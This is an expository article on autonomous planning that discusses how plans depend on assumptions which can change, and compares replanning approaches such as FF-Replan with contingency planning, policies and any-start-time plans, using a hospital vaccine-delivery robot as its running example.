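# Efficiency versus thoroughness in autonomous planning: why plans outlive the conditions they assume

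## How a plan comes to depend on conditions that can change

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can work out, before acting, which actions will achieve a goal. Planning software has scheduled the Mars rovers' work, organised sheet-metal bending and helped a bridge program win the 1997 computer world championship, according to Dana Nau's *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (2007). Engineers now put planners on general-purpose robots. Language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions (usually calls to software tools), also make plans, often in ordinary prose.

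A planner works from a description of the world at one moment, but the machine carries out the plan over the following minutes or days, while people lock doors, move things and change their minds. Checking every relevant fact before every step would catch most of these changes, but few systems have the time and computing power to do it. Skipping the checks saves both, and the plan works as long as the world stays as the planner described it.

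### The parts of a plan

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a box of vaccine from the pharmacy to a clinic. Its route runs along a corridor, up a lift and across a bridge. The trip takes 20 minutes, and the box stays cold for 35 minutes. The robot must keep out of an isolation ward.

A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides, represents a state by giving a value to each of a list of variables, for example that the robot is at the pharmacy, the box is on the robot, and the lift is working. An *action* is a change the robot can make. It has *preconditions*, facts that must hold for the robot to carry it out or for it to have its intended result, and *effects*, the new values it gives to variables. To ride the lift, the robot must be at the lift doors and the lift must be working, and the effect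 is that the robot is on the upper floor. A *goal* is a set of facts that should be true at the end, such as the box being at the clinic. A *plan* is a set of actions, with an order among them, meant to lead from the current state to the goal.

Write γ(s, a) for the state that the planner predicts when the robot performs action a in state s. A plan a₁, …, aₙ solves the problem if the preconditions of each action hold when its turn comes, so that

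γ(s₀, a₁) = s₁, γ(s₁, a₂) = s₂, …, γ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) = sₙ,

and the last state, sₙ, satisfies the goal. Everything in that chain after s₀ is prediction. The rule for computing it has two halves: the new state takes the values that the action's effects assign, and every variable that the effects leave out keeps its old value.

Much of a plan's dependence on the world comes from the second half of the rule. The action "go along the corridor" doesn't mention the lift, so the planner carries "the lift is working" forward from the pharmacy to the lift doors without checking it. Planners use the rule because it keeps descriptions short. Wertheim and Brafman (2025) point out in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* that a typical action changes only a few variables, so planning languages list only the changes.

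This dependence can be written as a *causal link*, which *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) defines as a triple: an action that makes a fact true, the fact, and a later action that needs it. In the vaccine plan, going along the corridor puts the robot at the lift, where it must be to ride. Riding also requires the lift to be working, but no action in the plan makes that true. That fact comes from the starting description and has to stay true from the moment of planning until the robot rides.

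The modeller may also have left the condition out of the model. Nau's slides distinguish properties that can vary from rigid ones, which stay the same in every state. In the slides' example, a robot moves containers between loading docks, and the map of which places adjoin is rigid. If someone records the two hospital floors as adjoining in this way because the lift has always run, the planner cannot represent a broken lift. An *assumption* is therefore anything the plan relies on staying true, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a precondition.

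Language-model agents often work without a written list of preconditions, so most of the conditions their plans rely on are unwritten. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) turns this into a method for testing agents that work in a computer terminal. The test-maker looks for a condition that successful runs relied on, such as a clean starting state, an available tool, default permissions or a fixed file path. The test then breaks that one assumption without changing the substance of the scoring, so that the task can still be solved another way.

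A *constraint* is a limit that any acceptable plan must respect, such as the 35 minutes or the ward. *Intent* includes the goal, the constraints and the priorities among competing aims. *When does a Human Replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) uses the word mainly for the priorities. For example, a person sending a robot across a building may want a particular balance between speed and stealth, which the destination alone does not convey.

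### The classical assumptions

For most of its history the field has concentrated on *classical planning*, which Nau's 2007 survey defines by eight assumptions. Three matter most here: the planner has complete knowledge of the state, including the initial state; each action has a single predictable outcome; and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The general model includes both the agent's actions and events outside its control, but classical planning assumes there are no such events. A related assumption lets the planner ignore anything that happens while it is planning.

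Two other assumptions of classical planning would cause problems in the hospital. Actions take no time, so a 35-minute limit can't be expressed directly. Goals describe only end states, so they can't include states to avoid along the way. A modeller can still keep the robot out of the ward by deleting every action that enters it, but then the constraint isn't written explicitly anywhere in the model, and a later modeller who adds a "missing" doorway to the map will remove the constraint without noticing.

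Nau concluded in 2007 that these assumptions exclude most problems of practical interest, and that Mars exploration and sheet-metal bending satisfy none of them. According to the 2025 slides, most real environments violate the assumptions and the planner's predictions will sometimes be wrong, but this is acceptable if the errors are infrequent and their consequences mild. Both conditions are facts about the environment, and a planner cannot establish either one using a model that contains no events.

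The slides also give examples of errors for a robot fetching an object from another room. Its gripper may slip on the doorknob, the door may be locked, or a navigation error may take it to the wrong room. Someone may put a different object on the robot, so that it can no longer pick up the one it came for. Someone may also hand it the right object, which makes the rest of the trip unnecessary. That last case is easy to overlook because the plan would still work.

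### What the assumptions save

A world described by n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states. Nau remarks that even very simple problems can have many orders of magnitude more states than there are particles in the universe, so planners search the states rather than list them all. Under the classical assumptions, a planner can follow one state at a time. A planner that is unsure of the state has to follow a *belief state*, the set of all states the world might be in, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ belief states. Five facts give 32 states and about 4.3 billion belief states.

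Complexity theory describes how the worst-case effort of deciding whether a plan exists grows with the size of the problem. In *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, Rintanen (2004) collected the known results and added the missing one, for an agent that sees part of the state.

| What the planner faces | Complexity of deciding whether a plan exists | What the worst case demands |
|---|---|---|
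| Known start, one outcome per action | PSPACE-complete | Memory that grows polynomially |
| Several possible outcomes, whole state visible | EXP-complete | Time that grows exponentially |
| Uncertain start or outcomes, nothing visible | EXPSPACE-complete | Memory that grows exponentially |
| Uncertain start or outcomes, part of the state visible | 2-EXP-complete | Time that grows as an exponential of an exponential |
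| Outcomes with probabilities, nothing visible, some risk of failure allowed | Undecidable | No algorithm answers every case |

Even classical planning is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that it is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as any other problem that can. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a planner can try every possible state as the halfway point and check each half in the same way. The halving goes only about log N levels deep, so the planner never stores many states at once, although it may run for an enormous time. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action is limited to two preconditions and two effects. If actions have no preconditions, however, finding a plan, though not necessarily the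 shortest one, takes only polynomial time. Preconditions, which make a plan depend on the state of the world, are therefore also part of what makes planning hard.

No known method solves every classical planning problem in polynomial time, though Bylander noted that nobody had proved such a method impossible. When actions can have several outcomes, planning is EXP-complete, and EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. Nau's slides give a higher complexity for classical planning, EXPSPACE-complete, because they describe problems with templates such as "move any robot to any adjoining place". Templates make the description much shorter, and complexity theory measures effort against the length of the description.

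These are worst-case results, and *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) cautions that they may not reflect the problems likely to arise in a given domain. The slides agree that the average case is often far easier. A planner that considers a lift failure can easily handle a hospital with one lift and a dozen corridors. The results do rule out a general method that drops the assumptions without extra computation. In robotics practice, Wertheim and Brafman likewise report that planning over a single assumed state is typically simpler and more efficient than planning over belief states, and that working out a response to every possible observation in advance is in many cases computationally infeasible.

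### Efficiency and thoroughness

People and organisations face a similar trade-off, which Erik Hollnagel named the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in *The ETTO Principle* (2009). They must divide limited time and effort between preparing an activity and carrying it out, and they cannot maximise both. In *Resilience Engineering*, Gordon Baxter defines efficiency as reaching a goal with as few resources as possible, and thoroughness as analysing the situation in enough detail to be confident that current conditions will lead to success without unwanted side effects. Too little analysis leads to wrong actions, and too much leads to actions that come too late to help.

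Hollnagel thinks failures have the same origins as successes, although accident investigators have tended to treat their origins as different. For example, a technician who skips a check because the last hundred checks found nothing is taking the kind of shortcut that got earlier jobs finished on time.

A planner also has limited computing time, and the vaccine warms while the robot deliberates. Carrying old facts forward makes the robot quick on an ordinary day but wrong on the day the lift stops. Baxter's list of reasons why people make the trade-off includes following the line of least effort, pressure from peers, and organisations that preach safety first while rewarding punctuality, none of which affect a route planner. People also strike the balance case by case, by rule of thumb, whereas a machine makes the trade-off only if its designers have put an algorithm for it into the software.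 The designer of a conventional planner has therefore given up thoroughness in advance for every run. A porter who hears an alarm may start checking more carefully, but a planner with a fixed checking rule will do so only if the rule covers alarms.

Language-model agents fit this picture less well. A developer can force such an agent to re-read its surroundings after every step, but if the developer leaves the choice open, how much the agent checks depends on its training and instructions rather than on an explicit rule in code. Its balance between efficiency and thoroughness may well shift from case to case, as a person's does. Hollnagel's principle also describes people and organisations, so it can suggest where to look for trouble in a planner, but it isn't evidence that any particular planner checks too little.

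David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, contrasts two attitudes to running a complex operation, "plan and conform" and "plan and revise". Woods argues that the choice between them is false, because adapting builds on having a plan. People recognise an event as a surprise only if they expected something else. This is clearest when the surprise is that something fails to happen, as when someone notices that a lift has not arrived because they expected it by now. The harm comes from relying too heavily on the plan. An organisation that presses its staff to follow the plan wears down their capacity to cope when events go beyond it, and becomes brittle, meaning that its performance drops steeply near the limits of what it can handle.

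Woods draws on space shuttle mission control and emergency medicine, where people did the adapting, but he also describes automation of every kind as brittle. The mechanism depends partly on people, and that part doesn't apply to an automated planner, which has no staff who hide their workarounds from management. The point about expectations applies more directly, because a robot could notice that something is wrong by comparing what happens with its plan and the states the plan predicts, if its software makes that comparison.

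### The lift stops

If the lift stops working while the robot is in the corridor, two other routes to the clinic remain. The ramp route takes 40 minutes from the pharmacy, which is too long because the box stays cold for only 35. The route through the isolation ward takes 22 minutes from the pharmacy, but it crosses the one area the robot must not enter.

No remaining route reaches the goal and respects both constraints. A planner that has only the goal, and prefers the faster route, will go through the ward. A planner that also has the rule about the ward, but not the time limit, will take the ramp and deliver spoiled vaccine. Both plans pass the test "the box is at the clinic". The staff would probably want the robot to call someone or take the box back to the refrigerator, but neither of those is a route to the clinic.

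The robot faces this choice only if the lift's failure changes what it does, and the news can get lost at three different points.

The robot has no connection to the lift's control system, so it can't detect the change until it reaches the doors. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where an agent keeps assuming a tool is available after the tool's state has changed. It proposes that agents use a limited number of probes to check selected facts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which diagnoses how agents fail on long tasks, includes a simulated robot whose gripper failed at random. The robot dropped the same block repeatedly because the agent never rechecked its surroundings after the drop.

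**The robot senses the change but doesn't check it against the plan.** The building's network sends a message that the lift is out of service, and the robot stores it, but no part of its software compares it with the remaining steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives similar examples. One agent ran a shell command that failed for lack of permission, then ran further commands that depended on its success. Another, after a slow page load and a pop-up banner, proceeded as if it had reached one person's profile while the screen still showed someone else's, and applied its actions to the wrong profile. Better sensors would not have helped either agent, because both already had the information that something had gone wrong.

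**The system makes the comparison and explains the mismatch away.** The lift has not come, but the robot keeps waiting because lifts are sometimes slow. *Being Efficient?*, an article on the diving-safety site The Human Diver, quotes one of the everyday rules that Hollnagel collected, "It is normally OK, there is no need to check", with the explanation that a thing may look suspicious but always works out in the end. In a conventional robot, this step may be a filter that discards odd readings as noise, while in a language-model agent it may be a sentence of reasoning. The step is often correct, because most odd readings are noise and most slow lifts do arrive, so it is hard to remove without making the robot stop for everything. It can also be hard to identify from outside, because an agent that ignores an error message may issue the same next command as one that reads and discounts it.

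Researchers have proposed four main ways to handle conditions that change after a plan is made. The first, which takes the least effort, is to commit to one plan and replan from the current state when an action fails, although Wertheim and Brafman object that the planner then keeps choosing actions based on strong and often unrealistic assumptions. The second, more cautious approach is to write a contingency plan before the robot sets out, with a branch for a broken lift, for example. The third, which Borrajo and Veloso take, is to monitor the conditions the plan depends on and direct the robot's perception to the facts that matter for the remaining steps. The fourth is to monitor whether the plan will still achieve its purpose, so that a robot delivering a vaccine stops if the vaccine would arrive warm, even if it can still reach the clinic by the ramp.

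## The case for committing to one plan and replanning when it fails

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues for commitment on the grounds that the world keeps changing while an agent works out whether its plan is still the best one. Unlike an agent with unlimited computing power, a real agent needs time to compare its options, and the longer it takes, the greater the chance that something changes and undermines the assumptions it is reasoning from. In the hospital, the lift may break down while the robot is still comparing routes.

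They propose that an agent treat an adopted plan as settled. The agent can then reason about a definite question, such as how to reach the lift, and ignore any option that conflicts with the plan. They also advise leaving plans partial, because an agent can't foresee the details of the distant future. For example, someone can decide to buy a book today and wait until they reach the till to choose between cash and a credit card.

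### A filter and an override

In their design, a *compatibility filter* drops new options that the agent cannot combine with its existing plan. A second component, the *filter override*, lists conditions under which the agent will suspend part of the plan and weigh it against an incompatible option. The agent may still decide to keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to fix a terminal's dead screen, because tubes often burn out, but finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is so much easier than fitting a tube that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, compares repair with replacement at length, and chooses repair. Repair is slightly better, but Rosie would have done more that day by fitting the new tube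 and moving on. In a third version, a slightly better spare tube is lying beside the terminal, and Rosie ignores it. Whether that was a mistake depends on how long the comparison would have taken, so a well-designed agent will sometimes knowingly pass over a better option.

The paper calls an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't. No override can get every case right. Triggering it only when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change would require making the decision first, and the agent might as well adopt the new option at once. Tuning the override to waste less time on reconsideration makes the agent miss more improvements, and vice versa.

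The 1988 paper left open what the override should contain. The philosopher Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that it must take less effort to run than the deliberation it triggers, or the agent could deliberate every time. Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough on some dimension it can assess with almost no effort, which for a delivery robot might be route length. Cariani also accepts that the filter is redundant when deliberation takes little effort for a given task, so the case for commitment weakens as deliberation gets easier.

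Replanning on failure combines Bratman and colleagues' argument for commitment with about the simplest override possible, in which the agent reconsiders when the state is not the one the plan predicted. Bratman and colleagues do not themselves recommend waiting for a plan to fail. They say that a full design would need an account of how the agent monitors its plans as its beliefs change, and they criticise earlier replanning systems for assuming that the world does not change during replanning.

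### How FF-Replan works

The best-known program of this kind is FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). It handles problems where an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. For example, a robot arm that tries to pick up a block may drop it.

1. **Make every action predictable.** The first version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every outcome into a separate action, so that "pick up the block and hold it" and "pick up the block and drop it" become two actions that the planner can choose between. Neither version passes the probabilities on to the planner.
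2. **Plan.** A fast classical planner called FF finds a sequence of these predictable actions that leads to the goal.
3. **Store the predictions.** FF-Replan simulates the plan and records each predicted state in a table, together with the action to take there.
4. **Act and look up the result.** It performs an action and observes the new state. If the state is in the table, it performs the action stored there. If not, it makes a new plan from that state and adds the new predictions to the table.

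This continues until the program reaches the goal. The planner, which takes the most computation, runs again only when the program finds itself in a state the plan did not predict. The program checks the complete state after every action. In the competitions a server supplied that state, but a robot has to assemble it from its sensors.

### The competition record

FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, although most of its rivals used the probabilities that it ignored. It did not enter in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on that year's 135 problems, and it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine domains.

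They called the program a strawman with obvious shortcomings. They credited its success to the speed of classical planners and to competition problems that did not test the full difficulty of planning with probabilities. Four problems from 2004 show where it did well and where it did badly. The table gives how many of each planner's 30 attempts reached the goal.

| Problem | Can a failure be irreversible? | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other planner |
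|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive; the driver can phone for a spare tyre | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Drive; only one of two routes has spare tyres | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Travel; each try at finishing a step will probably fail | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Stack blocks that may explode | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two driving problems come close to a controlled experiment. When the driver could phone for help, a flat tyre delayed the trip but FF-Replan always arrived. Without the phone, a flat tyre on the wrong route ended the trip, and FF-Replan arrived 7 times out of 30. In the travel problem, each attempt will most likely do nothing, so a planner that considers only the most likely result finds no way to the goal. The all-outcomes version assumes the action will succeed and repeats it until it does.

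FF-Replan's efficiency varied by domain. On the 2006 block-stacking problems it averaged 73 actions and 75 seconds per success, against 37 actions and 2 seconds for a planner that succeeded on every attempt. On that year's scheduling problems it averaged 105 actions and under a second, against 198 actions and 10 seconds for the official winner, which succeeded slightly more often. Jiménez, Coles and Smith objected that in some domains its plans are so fragile that it replans too often. *POrTAL* (2025), a robotics paper whose planner borrows from FF-Replan, describes a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. The robot could check the table on its way to the desk, but FF-Replan generally sends it to the desk first, and it has to come back if the cup isn't there.

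The early competitions also left out changes that the agent doesn't cause, such as the hospital's lift breaking down. According to Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024), in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, the language used for competition problems before 2011 allowed randomness only in the effects of the agent's own actions, such as a robot dropping a block. FF-Replan's victories are therefore good evidence that replanning works when the agent's own actions go wrong, but only indirect evidence that it works when outside events interfere.

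### Failures that replanning cannot undo

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in three steps or in six. The three-step route carries a 10% chance of a fall into a stairwell that the robot can't leave, and the six-step route is safe. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the fall and takes the shorter route. A planner that keeps every possible outcome does the same if it treats not falling as something it can choose. Replanning can't help after a fall, because no plan gets the robot out of the stairwell. The chance that ten trips on the short route all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

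The short route can still be the right one. Suppose reaching the goal is worth G, each step subtracts c, and a failed trip also takes three steps. The short route is then worth 0.9G − 3c on average and the long route G − 6c, so the long route is better whenever G is more than 30 times c. That might be true for vaccine but not for waste paper. FF-Replan takes the short route in both cases because it has discarded the 10% chance of failure.

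If a fall only put the robot back at the start after three steps, the short route would take an average of 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3, steps, well below the six steps of the longer route. The planner would then lose almost nothing by ignoring the risk.

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems defeat this kind of planner and called them "probabilistically interesting". The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it follows. At some point, the agent must also have a choice between two actions that could both still lead to the goal, one of which is more likely to lead to a dead end. If every route carries the same risk, no planner can do better than FF-Replan. A robot that can always pick up a dropped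 block has no dead end to avoid.

*Climber*, a tiny problem from Thiébaux and Little (2008), meets all the conditions. A person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one action and carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two actions and is safe. Both versions of FF-Replan choose to climb down without the ladder.

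Another way of making actions predictable does solve this problem. The planner treats each outcome as a separate action with a cost of −log p, where p is the outcome's probability, so the lowest-cost plan is the most probable sequence of outcomes. With natural logarithms, the route past the stairwell has a cost of 0.105 and the safe route has a cost of 0. According to the blog post, this method still fails on many other problems. For example, suppose one route has a door that opens on 60% of tries, with no limit on tries, and another has a 10% chance of a dead end. The door has a cost of 0.51 and the other route 0.105, so the planner chooses the route that might be a dead end, although a robot that kept trying the door would eventually get through.

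The weakness persists in newer planners. Gimelfarb and colleagues tested several on 155 problems from the 2011, 2014 and 2023 competitions. They scored the best result any planner achieved as 1, and a result no better than acting randomly or doing nothing as 0. Their GurobiPlan replaces random quantities with their averages and replans as it goes. With five seconds per decision, it scored 0.37 on Navigation, a domain designed with dead ends that a most-likely-outcome planner overlooks. PROST, which searches a tree of possible outcomes, scored 0.96. GurobiPlan did better on a domain about choosing university courses, where the planner has to reason back through chains of prerequisites, scoring 0.79 to PROST's 0.38. PROST also replans after every action, so replanning cannot by itself explain GurobiPlan's poor result on Navigation. A likelier explanation is that GurobiPlan's simplified model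 hides the dead ends.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the alternatives may be no better. In 2004, no other planner succeeded even once with the exploding blocks, including those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Boutilier (2000) argues in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* that when an agent sees only part of the state, computing the best behaviour under uncertainty is impossible for all but trivial problems. A classical plan with some monitoring is then a workable approximation, and it can use existing efficient planners. PROST's results have weakened this reply for problems where the agent sees the whole state.

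A planner can also keep most of FF-Replan and look one step ahead, using a method called policy rollout. The program simulates each action it could take now, lets FF-Replan finish the task in the simulation, and repeats this many times with random outcomes. It then compares the average lengths of the resulting plans. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the 2006 exploding-block problems and reported a significant improvement, but it had to run the planner many more times. Policy rollout therefore loses some of the computation that replanning saves, though it still takes less work than preparing a branch for every outcome in advance.

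Designers can sometimes remove the dead end instead. The phone did this in the driving problem, and a button that summons a porter would do the same for a hospital robot stuck in a stairwell. This works when somebody can reach the robot in time, so it suits a robot in a hospital better than one on Mars.

None of these replies solves the problem of finding out late that a plan has failed. Boutilier gives the example of a driver who learns about a traffic jam only on reaching it, when the remaining detours are worse than the ones available earlier. Similarly, the hospital robot can leave the vaccine in the refrigerator if it is told about the lift while still in the pharmacy, but by the time it reaches the lift doors, the vaccine is already warming. Schmalz writes in the abstract of the dissertation *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that replanners are a very efficient way to get a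 usable solution quickly, but that current ones can't guarantee that it will reach the goal.

### Replanning from an outdated model

FF-Replan recovers from a surprise only if its model still describes how actions work. Suppose the model includes the action "take the lift upstairs" but cannot represent a broken lift, and the lift has broken down. The robot performs the action and is still at the lift doors. The original plan passed through that state, so the table already holds an action for it, which is to take the lift. The robot tries again, and nothing in the algorithm makes it stop. Yoon and colleagues mention breaking out of loops as a possible improvement.

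In the travel problem, this persistence produced 30 successes out of 30. Probabilities can separate the two cases. Suppose the lift is out of order on one trip in a hundred, and a working lift fails to come on one call in ten. After one failed call, the chance that the lift is out of order is about 9%. After two it is 50%, and after three it is 91%. The robot should call again after the first failure and probably give up after the third, but a planner that has discarded the probabilities cannot calculate when to stop.

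Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues object in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2024) that replanning and plan repair, which changes only the broken part of a plan, both assume the model is accurate apart from minor discrepancies. After a lasting change in how the world works, both keep producing plans that fail. Their program, HYDRA, repairs the model instead. After each mission, it compares the model's predicted result with the actual one and computes a weighted score for the mismatch, in which a lost aircraft counts for 10. If the score passes a threshold, HYDRA tries small changes to the model, such as extending a missile's range by one map square. It predicts the result again under each change, looks for one that brings the prediction closer to the observation, and uses the repaired model for the next plan.

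Chao and colleagues tested HYDRA on simulated air missions against a radar station protected by a missile launcher. Each campaign had 20 battles, and from a randomly chosen battle onwards the simulation included a change that was absent from HYDRA's original model. They compared HYDRA with a version without detection and repair, which planned every battle from that original model. The table shows results from the more realistic of their two simulators, once the change had been introduced.

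| Change | Target destroyed, no repair | Target destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft survived, no repair | Aircraft survived, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles reach further | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Target is harder to destroy | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather on the route | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

In another campaign, an object the aircraft must not hit stood close to the target. The program without repair destroyed that object in every battle after the change. HYDRA destroyed it in 5% of those battles, because it called off the missions after it received a simulated news report of the mistake.

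The zeros support the claim that replanning from a wrong model repeats its failure. They are weaker evidence of how much of HYDRA is necessary, because the comparison program learned nothing from one battle to the next. A simple rule against reusing a route that had just failed might have closed some of the gap.

Repair also lowered the success rate while nothing had changed. Before the longer-range missiles appeared, the program without repair destroyed its target in every battle, and HYDRA did so in 78%. In the campaign with the tougher target, the figures were 100% and 83%. HYDRA's false-alarm rates in the two campaigns were 22% and 17%, the same as its failure rates. An unlucky miss may have set off a false alarm, or a false alarm may have spoiled a good model, and the published figures do not separate the two.

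When conditions change, HYDRA normally goes through at least one battle with the old model, because it revises the model only after a battle. Its designers chose by hand which parts of the model it could change, including missile ranges, bad-weather zones and the strength of targets. If something else changes, HYDRA may make the wrong repair. When new enemy fighters shot down aircraft, for example, it often increased the missiles' range in its model. It then planned a wider route around the launcher, which happened to avoid the fighters too.

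## The case for preparing for deviations before acting

The hospital robot can safely spend an extra minute planning while it is still in the pharmacy, and it loses some options once it sets off. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), give the example of someone who trusts a sunny forecast and leaves their umbrella at home. If it rains, they can replan, but they won't have the umbrella with them.

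Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, explain why a Mars rover can't rely on replanning alone. Its computer may be too slow to replan in time, because of limits on power and the need to withstand radiation. Mission staff have to approve risky actions in advance, and they typically send commands once a day. A backup system may need to warm up before use, and a landing leaves no time for that. Bresina and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1997 Pathfinder rover spent 40% to 75% of its time idle because plans had failed. The estimate doesn't show how much of that time better preparation would have saved.

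### How a contingency planner adds a branch

A *contingency plan* has branches prepared in advance for different outcomes. Pryor and Collins wrote a program called Cassandra that produces such plans. In one of their examples, the plan is to drive to Evanston, near Chicago, by Western Avenue if it is clear and by Ashland Avenue if it is not.

Cassandra begins like a classical planner, choosing actions whose effects meet the goal's requirements. It detects an uncertainty when the plan relies on an outcome Cassandra can't predict, here that Western is clear. It then makes a second copy of the goal, labelled for the case in which Western is blocked, and plans for that copy from scratch. The labels stop the new branch from relying on anything that is true only when Western is clear.

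Cassandra also adds a *decision step*, at which the driver chooses a branch by a rule: if Western is blocked, take Ashland, and otherwise take Western. The driver has to know whether Western is blocked to apply the rule, so Cassandra treats this knowledge as a precondition of the decision step and plans for it like any other. The finished plan sends the driver to check the traffic at the junction of Western and Belmont, where both routes are still available.

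The rule has to check enough conditions to distinguish the branches. In another example, kicking a locked door breaks either the lock or the agent's foot. If the foot breaks, the plan is to pick the lock and open the door. Picking a lock doesn't require a broken foot, so a rule with too few checks would let the agent choose that branch even when the kick had broken the lock. Cassandra therefore adds a check that the lock is intact.

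Each new uncertainty can split every existing branch, so ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. The number can be smaller because some uncertainties matter only in some branches. Pryor and Collins describe a package at one of two locations and an agent that will have one of two cars, which makes four combinations. If one location is within walking distance, the car doesn't matter there, and three branches are enough.

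Much of the growth is duplication. If the goal is to open a safe with an unknown combination and spend the money on dinner and a film, Cassandra writes a branch for every possible combination and repeats the dinner and film in each one. If each of ten possible obstacles on a road needed only a short detour, a planner that could rejoin its branches would need ten detours rather than 1,024 routes. Pryor and Collins looked for a way to rejoin branches, but every method they considered made planning much more complicated. They described their program as too slow for practical use.

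### A response for every state

A *policy* assigns an action to every state. After each step, the agent observes the state and looks up what to do. Cassandra's branches cover only the outcomes it predicted, whereas a policy works no matter how the agent reached its current state. If a cleaner pushes the robot into the wrong corridor, the policy has an action for that corridor. Pryor and Collins acknowledge this advantage, but point out that an agent following a policy has to test conditions at every step, while an agent with a contingency plan tests them only where the plan branches.

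A policy can also cover states from which success is uncertain. Cassandra produces a plan only if it can reach the goal in every case, so it has no plan for reaching a ski resort whose only road may be blocked by snow. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a planner for *best-effort* policies. From each state, such a policy guarantees reaching the goal if possible and otherwise takes actions that might reach it. The planner also identifies the states from which the goal cannot be reached, which for the vaccine robot would be the states in which to call a porter.

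Ginsberg (1989) objects in *Universal Planning* that the size of a table of responses must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even ignoring the time needed to build it. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million states. Ginsberg concludes that an agent has to do some of its thinking while it acts.

According to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), Marcel Schoppers, the main defender of such policies, replied that real planning problems have structure. For example, the rule "if the robot is at the lift doors and the lift is dead, call a porter" mentions only two facts. If there are twenty facts in all, it covers 262,144 states. Ginsberg's argument is about almost all possible policies, so it doesn't rule out a compact policy for a particular hospital, but it does mean a designer can't count on finding one.

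### Choosing what to prepare for

A rover's daily plan has around a hundred actions, and mission staff must be able to understand and test it. Bresina and colleagues conclude that a planner can prepare only for important deviations and must leave the rest to replanning. Drummond, Bresina and Swanson developed one method for doing this when scheduling telescopes. It starts with a plan for the expected case, simulates it many times, and adds branches where failure is most likely.

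Bresina and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. By the time the most likely failure occurs, the rover may have too little time or power left for any alternative. Similarly, the vaccine plan is most likely to fail at the lift doors, but a branch in the pharmacy is more useful.

Planning for the worst case is simpler but can be wasteful. In one example, a rover that plans this way takes a photograph worth 10 points. A more ambitious plan aims for images worth 100 points and averages 32, although it sometimes scores nothing.

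Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a deviation, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, outweighs the effort of preparing. A rare deviation can therefore be worth a branch in the plan if the robot can't undo it, as with the fall into the stairwell. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) addresses this kind of danger. The modeller lists the states that the agent must never enter, and the algorithms look for a policy that avoids them whatever outcomes the agent's actions have.

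A deviation may have a high cost even if the robot can undo it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) shows that a policy of retrying an action until it works can guarantee eventual success without limiting the total cost. A robot that drops a box on 40% of its loading attempts will drop it five times in a row about 1% of the time.

A planner can also use simulation to find where branches are needed. *POrTAL* does this for a robot that knows the building but not where an object is. It assumes one possible location, uses a classical planner to make a plan, and simulates that plan with the object in each of the other possible locations. Wherever the robot would see something the plan did not predict, such as an empty desk, it makes further plans from that point. When planning time was limited, the robot generally finished in fewer steps than with FF-Replan or with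 POMCP, a planner that explores possible actions more broadly. The advantage was clearest when uncertainty was moderate.

### Plans for any start time

In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) found that preparing for every case doesn't cause exponential growth when the changes in the world are known in advance but the agent's start time is not. Their *any-start-time plan* gives the best plan for each possible start time.

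In their example, a robot is waiting for a restaurant to finish cooking a meal. The fast road to the customer takes 10 minutes but has a railway crossing one minute along it, which a train closes from 15:20 to 15:40. The slow road takes 20 minutes and has no crossing.

| Robot leaves | Best plan | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15:19 | Fast road | 10 minutes after leaving |
| 15:19 to 15:29 | Slow road | 20 minutes after leaving |
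| 15:29 to 15:39 | Fast road, waiting for the train | 15:49 |
| After 15:39 | Fast road | 10 minutes after leaving |

The planner describes each route by its travel time Δ, the earliest departure α that involves no waiting, and the time β after which the route no longer works. A robot that leaves at time t, before β, arrives at

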